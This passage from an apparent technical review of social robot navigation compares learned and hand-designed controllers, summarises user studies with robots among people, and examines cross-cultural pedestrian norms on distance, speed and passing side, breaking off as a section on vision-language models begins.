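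Marpally and colleagues repeated the exercise with a different version of move_base and goals five metres ahead. The distances between planned and driven paths were similar on SCAND, MuSoHu and ACME. But the planner failed outright twice as often per minute on ACME as on SCAND, mostly because someone was standing at the goal. The driver reached that spot a few seconds later, when the person had probably moved.

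### Cloning on unfamiliar scenes

Raj and colleagues then trained a cloned policy on SCAND. On SCAND drives it had not seen, its paths were closer to the drivers' than those of the move_base planner. The team also recorded new drives in a laboratory, where people approached the robot head-on, crossed its path or walked in front of it. On these, move_base did as well as before, while the cloned policy got much worse and did less well than move_base. The cause was distribution shift, a difference between the situations in which a system is trained and those in which it has to work. In the most difficult of the new situations, though, Karnan reports that the cloned policy still did better than move_base.

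Larger networks show a similar pattern. ViNT and NoMaD, which steer robots from camera images, were both trained partly on SCAND. When Marpally and colleagues compared the networks' planned paths with those of human demonstrators, ViNT's final error was 0.46 metres on SCAND, 0.83 on MuSoHu and 0.85 on ACME. NoMaD's errors on the same datasets were 0.79, 1.53 and 1.44 metres. As with the prediction models, these figures combine the effects of unfamiliar data and harder scenes.

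Raj and colleagues therefore combined the planner with the cloned policy. They sorted the SCAND cases by whether move_base had come within the distance limit of the driver's path. They trained a classifier to predict when it would, and trained a cloned policy only on the cases where it had not. The hybrid uses the planner when the classifier predicts that it will do well, and the cloned policy otherwise. On both SCAND and the new drives, the hybrid did about as well as the better of the two methods.

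The hybrid needed more rules to run on real robots. The team made it switch methods only after enough recent votes from the classifier, so that it would not keep going back and forth. Whenever the robot came too close to an obstacle, the hybrid returned to the planner for a set time. The team chose the numbers in these rules by hand for each robot and location, so the learned part of the system operated under hand-written rules.

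They then tested the three methods with people, using a wheeled robot called Jackal at George Mason University and a legged one called Spot in Austin. Ten people took part in each scenario and, after each run, rated statements such as "The robot moved to avoid me". The table shows the average ratings, with the highest in bold.

| Robot and scenario | Planner | Cloned policy | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
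| Jackal, head-on | 2.66 | 3.63 | **4.04** |
| Jackal, intersection | 3.98 | 2.49 | **4.06** |
| Jackal, doorway | **4.08** | 2.84 | 3.89 |
| Spot, head-on | **3.73** | 3.41 | 3.70 |
| Spot, intersection | 2.72 | 3.13 | **3.48** |
| Spot, doorway | 3.29 | 3.54 | **3.82** |

The hybrid came first in four of the six scenarios and the plain planner in two. With the Jackal, the hybrid mostly used the planner at the intersection and the doorway, so their ratings there are close. The hybrid's clearest win was in the Jackal's head-on encounters, where the planner passed very close to people and the hybrid moved aside early. The planner's 2.66 in that scenario also shows that its 80% on SCAND is a poor measure of how it handles encounters in which someone is in the way.

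The cloned policy often avoided the person and then got lost. In one head-on run, it went round the participant but could not return to its route, and the researchers stopped it before it hit the wall. This is the build-up of small mistakes described above. A replay can't reveal it because the robot is put back on the driver's path at every step.

### Better cloning from the same data

Raj and colleagues used a simple form of behaviour cloning and say a more sophisticated method could replace it. In *Ratatouille*, Han, Vanniasinghe and colleagues (2025) tested how much a better training method could achieve without more data. They recorded 11 hours of driving on a university campus, mostly between classes, when 5 to 30 people were usually around the robot. Some pedestrians blocked it on purpose, and others were looking at their phones.

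Even so, in 73% of the data the robot was just following its planned route, so a policy could match most of the driver's actions without using information about people. To counter this, the team gave the network much less capacity for representing the route than for representing people. They also had it predict three actions at a time and first choose between left, straight and right, so that it would not average a left turn and a right turn into a path that led to a collision. Every 50,000 training steps, they moved the network's weights 30% of the way towards random values, which seems to have kept it able to learn.

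In simulation, these changes raised the success rate from 28% to 98%. In a real test with four to six people at a time, it rose from 38% to 79% (from 9 to 19 of 24 runs). A policy built with SCAND's cloning method succeeded in 25% of runs. The gap between 98% and 79% may be partly due to the simulated people following ORCA, and partly to sensor noise and delays on the real robot. The improved policy still occasionally clipped people while turning, both in the test and in a public food court, whereas the simple version often drove straight into them.

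One of the most effective changes was to add a mirror image of every recorded moment, with left and right swapped in both the scene and the driver's action. This doubled the data without new recordings and taught the robot to turn equally well in both directions. But mirroring also removes any preference for one side. If the driver kept right among people who keep right, half of the training examples now show a robot keeping left. Chen and colleagues also mirrored some of their practice trips, but their reward still penalised the wrong side. A cloned policy learns only from its examples, so an engineer who wants it to follow the local custom would have to add that rule by hand.

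## Experiments with people around real robots

A recording can't show how people would have reacted if the robot had moved differently, so researchers also test robots among people who can step aside, hurry past or stand in the way. *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on whether a robot behaves better when it predicts people's movements more accurately. It had 80 participants, half at the University of Michigan and half at the LAAS-CNRS laboratory in Toulouse.

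### Building towers around a robot

Two participants at a time built towers of coloured blocks in a workspace 3.5 metres square. They had to fetch blocks from both sides, so they kept crossing each other's path and the robot's. The robot drove from table to table, and the researchers told participants that it was monitoring their progress. Each pair completed five trials of about three and a half minutes and filled in a questionnaire after each one.

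The robot used the same controller in every condition, and only its forecast of people's movements changed. The controller compared candidate motions by how far they brought the robot towards its next table, how much they intruded on personal space and whether they left the workspace. In one condition the robot made no forecast because it did not perceive people, a setup that Stratton and colleagues describe as common practice in industrial robotics. Two conditions used simple forecasts, one with people standing still and the other with people walking on in a straight line. A fourth used a learned forecast from the Human Scene Transformer, a neural network trained on one of the five ETH and UCY scenes. The last used a forecast from CoHAN, the hand-designed planner based on the assumption that people and the robot will cooperate.

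The table gives the average displacement error in metres over 4.8 seconds and the mean discomfort on a nine-point scale. Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) published the discomfort ratings in *Bi3*, along with 10.5 hours of movement data. The ratings come from 40 people in Toulouse but only 17 in Michigan, where participants could keep their answers out of the data set.

| Forecast | Error, Michigan | Error, Toulouse | Discomfort, Michigan | Discomfort, Toulouse |
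|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2.79 | 3.12 |
| Standing still | 1.44 | 1.25 | 2.73 | 2.42 |
| Straight line | 1.15 | 0.93 | 2.87 | 2.35 |
| Learned network | 1.20 | 1.09 | 3.00 | 2.28 |
| CoHAN | 1.51 | 0.95 | 2.95 | 3.20 |

All the forecasts were poor. The straight-line forecast had an error of 0.39 metres on ETH and UCY, but here people kept stopping and turning at the tables, and a metre is a large error in a room this size. The learned network did slightly worse than the straight-line forecast at both sites.

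People nevertheless accelerated and braked less around the robot when it predicted their movements with the network than when it assumed they would walk in a straight line or stand still. The network also received the most praise. One participant wrote that the robot seemed "remote controlled by a human", much as viewers often took Kretzschmar and colleagues' learned paths for human ones. In the questionnaires, people reported significantly less discomfort with the network than with the robot that ignored them, but there was no significant difference between the network and the two simple forecasts.

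The network's ranking also differed between sites, with the lowest mean discomfort rating of the five in Toulouse and the highest in Michigan. The Michigan differences could easily be due to chance, since they come from 17 people whose individual ratings typically varied by more than a point.

CoHAN did worse than simpler forecasts on several measures. People reported more discomfort with it than with the straight-line or standing-still forecast, and more frustration than with the standing-still forecast. They also took less direct paths with CoHAN than in any other condition. Its main advantage was that people and the robot together completed more of their tasks than with the standing-still forecast.

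However, Stratton and colleagues did not test CoHAN as its designers built it. They used it only to make forecasts for their own controller, and they switched off its rule of backing out of narrow passages. Because CoHAN's forecasts were slow to compute, the robot updated its plan eight times a second, compared with 50 for the simple forecasts. Early trials suggested that eight was fast enough.

People moved most smoothly around the robot that ignored them, and the group got more done than with either the network or CoHAN. One participant said it "seemed more predictable". It drove directly to its tables at no more than 0.3 metres per second, so people could work around it. But mean discomfort with it in Toulouse was 3.12, compared with 2.28 for the network. People can evidently walk smoothly around a machine that makes them uncomfortable, which makes it hard to measure considerateness from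 movement alone.

### Why more accurate forecasts did not help

Across the four conditions with a forecast, lower prediction error did not significantly reduce discomfort or how demanding people found the task. In trials with lower error, people moved more smoothly but completed their tasks more slowly.

Those two effects on movement may have little to do with the robot. People who hurry get more done, but they also change speed more sharply and are harder to predict, so productive trials could have larger errors whatever controller the robot used.

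Stratton and colleagues argue that the benefit is missing because displacement error measures how far off a forecast is, but not in what way. Suppose a person walking at one metre per second will cross the robot's path in 2.4 seconds. One forecast puts their speed at 0.8 metres per second and another at 1.2. Both have an average displacement error of 0.52 metres over 4.8 seconds, but the person reaches the crossing point after 3 seconds in the first forecast and after 2 seconds in the second. A robot that needs 2.7 seconds to get clear will drive into the person's way if it uses the first forecast and wait if it uses the second. When the researchers grouped real forecasts with nearly identical displacement errors, the forecasts in each group still differed widely in how well they predicted speed and direction.

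In the Toulouse comparison, the errors of CoHAN and the straight line differed by two centimetres, but mean discomfort was 3.20 with CoHAN and 2.35 with the straight line.

Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa (2023) had already raised doubts in an earlier experiment, reported in *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds*. They put Social GAN and a straight-line predictor into the same controller on a self-balancing robot. In one condition, three people and the robot crossed a 3.6 by 4.5 metre room. In the others, one person either walked straight ahead without avoiding the robot or suddenly turned back. The table shows the predictors' average displacement errors in metres.

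| Predictor | Three cooperative people | Person who did not yield | Person who turned back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social GAN, 20 guesses | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Social GAN, one guess | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Straight line | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.46 |

The version with 20 guesses was the most accurate throughout, though more guesses also give a model more chances to be close. With one guess, the network was more accurate than the straight line only when people cooperated. No difference in how close the robot came to people or how long it took was statistically significant.

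Poddar and colleagues suggest that even the best forecasts were too inaccurate for such a small room. They also point out a problem with joint prediction, in which the network forecasts the robot's path together with everyone else's. If the controller chooses a different path for the robot, the forecast for the people is based on a robot movement that never happens.

After the trials, participants said informally that the robot with Social GAN felt safer and more comfortable. The researchers had no questionnaire to check this, but it is consistent with the praise for the learned network in Michigan and Toulouse. Learned forecasts may make a robot's movement feel better in ways that distance and travel time don't measure. A few enthusiastic participants may also have made most of the comments.

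In another recent experiment, *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot* (2026) compares two hand-designed controllers based on social forces with versions that also predict two seconds ahead. Adding prediction did not significantly change volunteers' ratings of comfort, smoothness, distance or speed. Some volunteers mistook the robot's cautious stops for hesitation.

### Who gives way

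Stratton and colleagues also examined who did the avoiding. They used a measure called responsibility, which Probst, Wenzel and Dasi (2025), in *Responsibility and Engagement*, explain in detail. It starts from the distance d at which the centres of two agents would pass if both kept their current speed and direction. If r₁ and r₂ are their radii, the conflict between them is

max(0, 1 − d / (r₁ + r₂))

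The conflict is 1 if two agents are on a direct collision course and 0 if they would just miss each other. An agent's contribution is the difference between the conflict after it changes its movement and the conflict if it had carried on as before.

In the corridor from the first section, the robot and the pedestrian each have a radius of 0.25 metres. They are heading straight for each other, so the conflict is 1. If the pedestrian veers so that their centres would pass 0.2 metres apart, the conflict falls to 0.6. If the robot then turns enough to increase that distance to 0.5 metres, the conflict falls to zero. The pedestrian has resolved 40% of the conflict and the robot 60%. The full measure also gives a conflict more weight as the encounter gets closer, starting 12 seconds before it.

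In Stratton and colleagues' results, a positive score means an agent moved out of a collision course, and a negative score means it moved further into one. The robot scored higher than the people at both sites. In Toulouse, the robot averaged 0.183 and the people 0.024. In Michigan, the robot averaged 0.032 and the people −0.041, so people there moved slightly into the robot's way on average.

The measure can misjudge people in this setting because Probst and colleagues treat continuing at the same speed and in the same direction as an agent's normal behaviour. A participant who turned towards a table to get a block could get a negative score just because the robot was nearby. Probst and colleagues also warn that the score is not a moral judgement. Someone whom a robot overtakes from behind contributes nothing to avoiding it, but isn't being inconsiderate.

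Even so, CoHAN's errors support the finding. Its forecasts assume that people will do their share of the yielding, and its error was 0.56 metres higher in Michigan, where people yielded least, than in Toulouse. The other forecasts' errors differed by only 0.11 to 0.22 metres between the sites.

This is a problem for norms learned from recordings of people among people. A robot that has learned from these recordings to expect people to make room may move into a gap that never opens. The recordings can still teach a robot how people walk, and the learned network was trained only on them.

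An engineer also cannot assume that people yield less to robots. Pedestrians adapted more to Gonon and Billard's wheelchair than it adapted to them, and Probst and colleagues cite studies in which people do much of the avoiding around robots in public places. Who yields more probably depends on the robot and on what people are doing. The tower builders had a task to finish, and the robot was slow. In Michigan, the robot was also small, and participants often ignored it and reached around it to place a block.

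Trautman and colleagues had a similar experience in their university cafeteria. In denser crowds, diners hardly noticed the first version of the robot, which had a laptop on top and a camera at about waist height. The team added a torso, a head and the sun hat before running the trials in which joint prediction was much safer. That advantage may therefore have depended partly on these additions, because joint prediction relies on people making way for the robot, which they can do only if they see it.

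The cafeteria trials also show that a robot that expects no help from the people around it can get stuck in a crowd. The team tested a simple planner that drove straight towards its goal and slowed down or stopped whenever a collision seemed likely. It was always safe, but it stopped making progress once there were more than 0.55 people per square metre. The best joint planner was almost as fast as human operators at most densities, although the operators never needed an emergency stop in their 85 of the 488 runs. Trautman and colleagues note that people can't tell whether a robot that has stopped completely is waiting for them or switched off. They did not ask diners to rate any of the planners.

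### Making the robot's intention visible

A robot can also influence how people respond by showing early what it will do. Mavrogiannis and colleagues hand-designed a method called Social Momentum, in which the robot exaggerates its move to one side so that people can see how it will pass. They studied it with groups of three people in a laboratory, and Stratton and colleagues built on that experiment.

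Goyal and colleagues tested which intention a robot should signal in a hallway. Participants walked more smoothly when the robot signalled the side on which it would pass than when it signalled its destination, particularly if it updated its choice as they moved. They also found the encounter less demanding. This makes sense, because a pedestrian only needs to know how to get past the robot.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with 45 people who were distracted. Clear signals still helped them walk smoothly, but their ratings did not consistently improve. A signal may therefore help someone who has not consciously noticed it. A questionnaire alone might not show this benefit, just as movement data alone would not have shown the discomfort in Toulouse.

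### Learned and hand-designed controllers side by side

Stratton and colleagues changed only the forecast and kept the same hand-written costs, so they did not compare a learned controller with a hand-designed one. Few experiments with people make that comparison. In Raj and colleagues' trials, the cloned policy beat the plain planner in some scenarios and lost to it in others, and their hybrid performed best most often.

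The most extensive recent comparison leaves out learned controllers. *RESONATE* (Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues, 2026) tested eight hand-designed controllers in eight situations, such as passing in a hallway or turning into a narrow passage, with 30 participants and 320 runs. The researchers had intended to include reinforcement learning, but most of the policies failed to reach their goals reliably outside simulation. One popular policy could make a decision only every two seconds on the robot's computer, so the robot would have travelled 1.2 metres between decisions at its top speed of 0.6 metres per second. The hand-designed controllers all ran 20 times a second. A faster computer would reduce the delay, but it would not help the policies handle unfamiliar situations.

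Even among hand-designed methods, it is hard to tell from the results which is best. The table gives the share of successful runs and participants' average ratings out of 5 for four of the controllers. The dynamic window approach compares the speeds and turns available to the robot at each moment, while the path-sampling controller compares many longer motions, as Mundane's controller does.

| Controller | Hallway, success | Hallway, rating | Narrow turn, success | Narrow turn, rating |
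|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic window with Gaussian costs around people | 100% | 2.25 | 100% | 3.05 |
| Path sampling without social costs | 100% | 3.60 | 60% | 3.85 |
| Path sampling with social-force costs | 100% | 3.85 | 100% | 3.80 |
| ORCA | 60% | 2.60 | 20% | 2.44 |

The dynamic window controller with Gaussian costs was the most reliable of the eight and succeeded in every run. But in the hallway, participants rated it well below both path-sampling controllers. In the narrow turn, they gave the highest rating to the controller without social costs, although it failed in two of its five runs. ORCA stayed out of people's intimate zones better than any other controller, but it kept changing direction, and participants gave it low marks for natural movement in most situations. Trepella and colleagues conclude that people care about more than distance. Each combination of controller and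 situation had only five runs, so most of the differences are tendencies rather than firm findings.

*RESONATE* also shows that a social cost can help one controller and harm another, so an engineer can't judge a hand-written norm without knowing what kind of planner will follow it. Adding social-force costs to path sampling raised its success rate in the narrow turn from 60% to 100%. Adding them to the dynamic window approach lowered that method's success rate from 100% to 20%, because the robot stopped in the corner just as the pedestrian appeared.

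*Learning to Tune Like an Expert* (2025) compares two ways of combining learning with a hand-designed planner. In one, a model that has learned from experts' settings adjusts the parameters of classical planners to suit the scene but leaves their hand-designed rules unchanged. In a user study, this approach scored higher on all five scales than the other, which was based on reinforcement learning. The scales included pedestrians' sense of safety and users' comfort.

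In *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions*, Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026) had 32 people walk towards a robot that used one of two social-force controllers or, for comparison, that a hidden operator steered. One controller was the ordinary social force model, and the other reacted to the time left before a collision as well as to distance. Participants found the second more comfortable, with a median rating of 4 out of 5 compared with 3 for the ordinary model.

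Participants were slightly more comfortable still when the operator steered at a constant 1.4 metres per second, and they rated that movement as clearly smoother. The operator's average closest distance to them was 0.95 metres, compared with 0.99 for the better controller, so extra distance doesn't explain the ratings. Jafari and colleagues could not say what made the operator's steering feel smooth. Demonstrations are most useful in cases like this, where people can produce the right behaviour but engineers can't yet describe it. But the team did not test a learned policy on the same participants. Their comparison with one relies on figures from other researchers, including a success rate measured in simulation.

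### Robots at work

Researchers' accounts give some indirect support to the common claim that companies prefer hand-designed planners. Stratton and colleagues say that factory robots commonly don't react to people, and that warehouses don't let people and robots move freely in the same areas. Trepella and colleagues' difficulties suggest a practical reason to be wary of learned policies, since a company can't deploy a robot that works only in simulation. But neither team examined the software of commercial delivery robots, so their findings don't show what those robots ran in 2026. A company could also use learned models to detect and predict people while keeping hand-written rules for the robot's own movements.

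Results from an open laboratory may not carry over to the buildings where delivery robots work. *Look Further* (2026) describes an experiment with 42 participants and a delivery robot for residential buildings. One of the robot's behaviours used longer-range detection to move away from people. In head-on encounters, participants rated this behaviour as safer and smoother than the three alternatives. It brought no improvement in a residential setting with limited visibility, presumably because the robot can't make room for someone it hasn't yet detected. Many participants said afterwards that they had barely noticed any difference between the behaviours.

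### Short sessions with slow robots

The people in these experiments don't represent everyone a delivery robot would meet. All the Michigan participants were between 18 and 29, and most of the Toulouse participants were under 30. Both groups reported a fairly high level of experience with robots. Trepella and colleagues recruited Italians aged 20 to 40, about three-quarters of them men, and the volunteers in *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot* were young male engineers who already trusted robots. Results from these groups can't show how a child, an older person or someone with a walking stick would react.

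The tower builders also spent only about 17 minutes with the moving robot. They had time to notice an annoying habit, but the study can't show how they would treat the same robot after a month. They might learn to rely on it or stop making room for it.

Most of the robots were slow, too. The one used in Michigan and Toulouse took almost 12 seconds to cross the room. At that speed, people can make up for nearly any mistake by walking around the robot, so a bad forecast has few consequences. Prediction could matter more at the speeds Jafari and colleagues used, which were up to nine times as high.

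People in Michigan moved faster and more smoothly than those in Toulouse but reported more discomfort. The two sites also used different robots. The one in Michigan weighed 24.5 kilograms and was about 33 centimetres wide, while the one in Toulouse weighed 227 kilograms and was twice as wide. The Michigan robot sometimes got stuck in front of a table that someone needed, which could account for some of the discomfort. The Michigan participants were also younger. Stratton and colleagues can't separate these possible causes from cultural differences, which would require running both robots in both places.

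## Surveys and street observations across countries

Researchers have also compared countries without using a robot, by asking people how close a stranger may stand, timing walkers in a queue or filming crowds from above. Their results suggest that which side people pass on depends mainly on the country. Distance and speed seem to depend at least as much on crowding and the kind of place as on the country.

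### How close a stranger may stand

The largest of these surveys is about conversation, not walking. In *Preferred Interpersonal Distances*, Sorokowska, Sorokowski and colleagues (2017) surveyed 8,943 people in 42 countries. Participants saw a drawing of two figures at either end of a 220-centimetre scale and imagined being the one on the left. They marked how close the other could come for a conversation to stay comfortable, first for a stranger, then an acquaintance, then someone close.

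The minimum distance people preferred to keep from strangers ranged from about 80 centimetres in Argentina to about 140 in Romania, with England near the middle at about a metre (Jarrett, 2017, *You're in my space! How preferred interpersonal distance varies across the world*). *How we define 'personal space' varies from person to person* (MinnPost, 2017) gives about 90 centimetres for the United States, which ranked 13th for tolerating closeness, one place ahead of Germany.

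In their text, Sorokowska and colleagues report an overall average of 135 centimetres for strangers, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The number is identical to the intercept of their statistical model, which is not an average. An engineer who programmed a robot with this number would give everyone roughly the distance that Romanians prefer. Romania's figure is also weakly supported, because it comes from only 56 people, 48 of them women.

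Edward Hall, who defined the four zones of personal space, also divided the world into "contact" cultures in southern Europe, Latin America and the Arab countries, and "non-contact" cultures in North America, northern Europe and Asia. Argentina and Peru fit this scheme, but Saudi Arabia was among the three countries that wanted the most distance from strangers, and Austria was among the five that wanted the least. So an engineer can't work out a suitable distance from the region alone.

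Age and gender had small effects. Women wanted strangers about 4 centimetres farther away than men did. Older people kept more distance from acquaintances and from people they were close to, with a 50-year age difference adding about 4 centimetres. People in warmer places let strangers come closer, by about 8 centimetres for every ten degrees.

The distances people mark in surveys can change quickly, and people do not always act on them. *COVID-19 and social distancing* compares a survey from two years before the pandemic with one from mid-2021. Preferred distances grew by 54% overall and rose in every country, yet participants also reported touching one another more. A 54% increase would raise the American figure from 90 centimetres to almost 140, about the Romanian figure in the first survey.

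### The people behind Hall's zones

The zones that engineers turned into navigation costs are based on a much narrower group. In *The Hidden Dimension*, Hall describes the people he observed and interviewed as healthy, middle-class adults, mainly from the north-eastern seaboard of the United States. Many worked in business or the professions, and many "could be classified as intellectuals".

Hall began by talking to the linguist George Trager from different distances while Trager stood still. They measured the distance wherever both agreed that Hall's voice had shifted. This gave eight distances, which Hall later reduced to four. He based the boundaries on what people can sense or do. The intimate zone ends where one person stops feeling the other's body heat, and the personal zone ends about where two people with outstretched arms can just touch fingers. It isn't obvious that either boundary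 means much for someone walking past a machine, which has no breath or smell.

Hall called the zones "only a first approximation" and warned that they did not represent people, or even Americans, in general. He noted that Black and Spanish Americans and people from southern European cultures had very different patterns. He added that noise or dim light usually brings people closer together. A costmap records a distance such as 1.2 metres without any of these qualifications.

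A hand-written norm can reflect a particular culture, just as a recording can, even if the engineer never thought about culture. But an engineer who learns where the 1.2-metre figure came from can easily change it.

### Queues in India, Germany and France

Countries may also differ in how people react to crowding. In *Comparison of Pedestrian Fundamental Diagram Across Cultures*, Chattaraj, Seyfried and Chakroborty (2009) compared people walking in single file round a 17.3-metre loop, with up to 34 on it at once. The researchers told the walkers not to overtake or push.

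Alone on the loop, Indians walked at 1.27 metres per second and Germans at 1.24, which is not a significant difference. The two groups differed only once the loop filled up. Chattaraj and colleagues described each group with a straight line:

h = a + b·v

Here h is the length of loop available per person, in metres, and v is the walking speed. The number a is the space each person takes up at a standstill, and b is the extra space they need for each additional metre per second. The Indian group had an a of 0.22 and a b of 0.89, and the German group had 0.36 and 1.04, so the Germans needed more room at any speed.

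*Properties of pedestrians walking in line* (2011) adds a French group, with a = 0.45 and b = 0.75. The table shows the speeds that the three lines give, in metres per second.

| Space per person | India | Germany | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 metres | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

At 0.3 metres per second, the German line allows 67 centimetres per person and the Indian line 49. A robot tuned in Germany would therefore leave almost 20 centimetres more space than the people around it in an Indian queue. The French group walked faster than the German group when each person had a metre of space, but slower when each had half a metre, so even neighbouring countries can't be ranked simply. *Properties of pedestrians walking in line* nevertheless suggests "a kind of universality". In the French and German data, walkers went from loosely to tightly constrained at about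 the same speed.

It is also unclear how much of the difference between India and Germany is due to culture. The Indian walkers were all men, while the German group was mixed. Chattaraj and colleagues' significance tests also treat 139 measurements in India and 170 in Germany as independent, although slow walkers hold up everyone else in a single file, so the difference looks more certain than it is. *Experimental examination of the alleged influence of cultural differences* (2022) extends the comparison to China and Ghana, and still describes the influence as "alleged" in its title.

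### Passing sides in four countries

ACME's overhead recordings show people going about their day. Marpally and colleagues took every pair of moving pedestrians who came within four metres of each other and noted the direction from one to the other when they were closest. In Germany and the United States, the other person was usually on the left, which means that people passed on the right. All three American universities showed the same pattern.

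In Japan and Singapore, people tended to pass on the left in open areas and wide corridors. This preference was weaker than the preference in the other two countries, and weaker still in narrow corridors. In all four countries, people preferred to pass on the side they drive on.

The measure may understate the convention in busy places because it includes people walking in the same direction. When two people keep right as they pass head-on, each has the other on the left. When one person overtakes another on the left, the faster walker has the slower one on the right, and the slower walker has the faster one on the left, so the pair is little evidence of a shared side. The Japanese and Singaporean sites were crowded, and people there often followed one another closely.

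Distances varied less clearly between countries. In open areas, people kept a similar space in front of them in every country, with slightly less in Germany and slightly more in the United States. In corridors, the space in front was larger in the United States and Singapore, at close to 2.5 metres. People left less room to the side in corridors than in the open. Marpally and colleagues warn against attributing differences between countries to culture, because two corridors with the same label may have different widths.

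Walking speed varied more between sites than between open areas and corridors at the same site. Marpally and colleagues conclude that culture and the general character of a location affect speed more than layout does, but their data can't separate culture from the character of the location. People walked faster in Bonn, where all the recordings were made outdoors, and in Singapore, where many were. They walked more slowly at the two Japanese sites, a science museum and a crowded university. Speed may therefore depend more on being outdoors, or on having room to walk, than on culture.

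Germany and Singapore each have only one site in this comparison, so any difference between them could come from the country or from the site. Only the results on which side people pass have a reasonable check, since those from three American universities match one another and the expected custom. A similar check for speed and distance would need observations at other sites, such as a museum in Germany or an uncrowded outdoor path in Japan.

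### What people want from a robot

People may not want the same thing from a robot as from another pedestrian. For *Cultural Differences in how an Engagement-Seeking Robot should Approach a Group* (2014), Joosse and colleagues surveyed people online in China, the United States and Argentina. Respondents preferred a robot that stayed out of people's intimate zone. Chinese respondents accepted closer approaches than Americans did, while Argentinians answered much like Americans.

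Argentinians wanted less distance from human strangers than people in any other country Sorokowska and colleagues surveyed. A country's preferences about people may therefore be a poor guide to its preferences about robots, although the two surveys had different participants and different questions. Participants in both surveys imagined an encounter, and neither survey was about a robot trying to get past someone.

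ACME reports newer evidence from real encounters, but it shows what the robots' operators thought was needed, not what pedestrians wanted. In Singapore and Spain, the operators could make the robot say "Excuse me", "Please give way" or "Attention, robot here". The Spanish operators used the last phrase mostly when few people were around, while the Singapore operators used it in both sparse and dense crowds.

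Marpally and colleagues attribute this difference to the Singaporean robot being easy to overlook. It was a four-legged machine at most 40 centimetres tall, while the Spanish one stood 1.33 metres high, so the difference may not be cultural. In Japan, operators walked holding a suitcase-shaped robot by its handle and spoke much less often, partly because pedestrians responded to the person and not to the suitcase. When operators did say "Excuse me", it was often because they had made someone change course well before the two came close. A penalty based only on distance would miss that kind of disturbance.

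Marpally and colleagues plan to run several robots at the same location, which would help separate the robot's effect from the country's.

### Half the recordings from each side

A written passing rule is easy to adapt. Lu's hallway layer penalizes the left side, so an engineer taking the robot to Japan only has to penalize the right side instead. SA-CADRL needs retraining with the penalty zones on the other side. In both cases somebody has to know the custom is different. If nobody does, the robot will be on the wrong side in every encounter, though that consistency will make the mistake easy to trace.

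A learned policy needs recordings from the new place. Nguyen and colleagues hoped other groups would copy their helmet and record walks around the world, so that robots could suit both cultures where people walk close together and those where they keep apart. But adding recordings from more countries can make a policy worse if nothing in its input indicates which country the robot is in.

Suppose the robot in the 2.5-metre corridor learns by behaviour cloning, with half its demonstrations from a country that keeps right and half from one that keeps left. Let y be the robot's distance to the right of the centre line, in metres. Drivers in the first country hold the robot at 0.75, which leaves 25 centimetres to the wall, and drivers in the second hold it at −0.75. The average squared error is

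½(y − 0.75)² + ½(y + 0.75)² = y² + 0.5625

This is smallest when y is zero, so the robot drives down the middle, a position that no driver in either country chose. Drivers in either country would have left a gap of a metre if the pedestrian also stayed 25 centimetres from the wall, but the pooled policy leaves the pedestrian only 25 centimetres on either side.

Real datasets are rarely this balanced. About 81% of ACME's pedestrian tracks come from Japan and Singapore. If 80% of the corridor demonstrations kept left, the best value of y would be −0.45. The robot would then pass a pedestrian who keeps left with a gap of 70 centimetres, but it would be on a collision course with one who keeps right, with their bodies overlapping by 20 centimetres. It would therefore perform worse in the country with fewer recordings. ACME's pedestrians follow their conventions less strictly than the drivers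 in this example, so a model trained on them would probably lean less to one side.

A policy can avoid the middle by choosing a side before it chooses a path, as Han and colleagues' policy does. Evenly split data would still not favor either side, so the policy might choose wrongly in half of its encounters in each country. In the 80% example, a policy that always chose the more common side would be wrong every time in the country that keeps right.

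The simplest remedy is to give the policy the country as an input. The robot could also watch the people around it. Suppose it doesn't know whether it is in a place where 80% of pairs pass on the left or one where 80% pass on the right. It can be more than 95% sure once it has seen three more passes on one side than on the other, which takes about five encounters on average. If the convention holds only 55% of the time, it needs to see 15 more passes on one side to be that sure, which usually takes more than a hundred encounters. Pedestrians there can't rely much on the convention either, and the robot would do better to respond to the person in front of it.

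### Differences within one country

Nationality may matter less than who is walking, how crowded the place is and what people are doing there. *Interpersonal value regulates infection-risky social contact across 61 societies* reports that differences between societies account for only about 3% of the variation in how comfortable people are with close contact, and 7% in whether they touch when greeting. At 3%, the societies' averages vary about a sixth as much as individuals do, so a robot can infer very little about someone's comfort with close contact from where they come from.

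In the single-file experiments, too, crowding affected walking speed more than country did. Reducing the space per person from one metre to half a metre slowed the German group by 0.48 metres per second and the Indian group by 0.56. At the same spacing, the two groups differed by 0.18 to 0.26 metres per second. Details of an encounter can also change how close people come. *Perceived Interpersonal Distances* (Chen, Lee and Rahman, 2023) found that among 200 young Taiwanese and Southeast Asians living in the same place, distance depended significantly on the other person's gender and on mask-wearing.

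Sorokowska and colleagues' results fit this position less well, since age and gender shifted the average distance by a few centimetres, while the highest and lowest averages among the 42 countries differed by 60 centimetres. But many countries, like Germany and the United States, had similar averages, and people of the same age and gender can also differ a great deal.

The argument is much weaker for the passing side. People can prefer different distances without causing much trouble, but a passing side is useful only if most people in a place expect the same one. An engineer who moves a robot from Bonn to Singapore should therefore change the side first. Distance and speed may need more adjustment between two buildings in the same city. A policy trained only on visitors to the Japanese museum might learn the local side but still be too slow for the nearest railway station.

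## Robots that take their norms from vision-language models

Hand-written or learned norms cover a situation, such as someone cleaning a window from a ladder, only if an engineer foresaw it or filmed it. A vision-language model has trained on text and images from much of the internet, which cover far more situations than any set of robot recordings. The robot's software can send such a model a picture of the scene and a question about what a polite robot would do.

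The robot then has to turn the model's answer into motion. *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (Cai, Yamasaki and Xiao, 2026) sorts existing systems by what the model supplies. The model can choose among candidate paths, score behaviour, label a map, produce an intermediate cue such as a waypoint, or output the action itself.

### Advice as a cost

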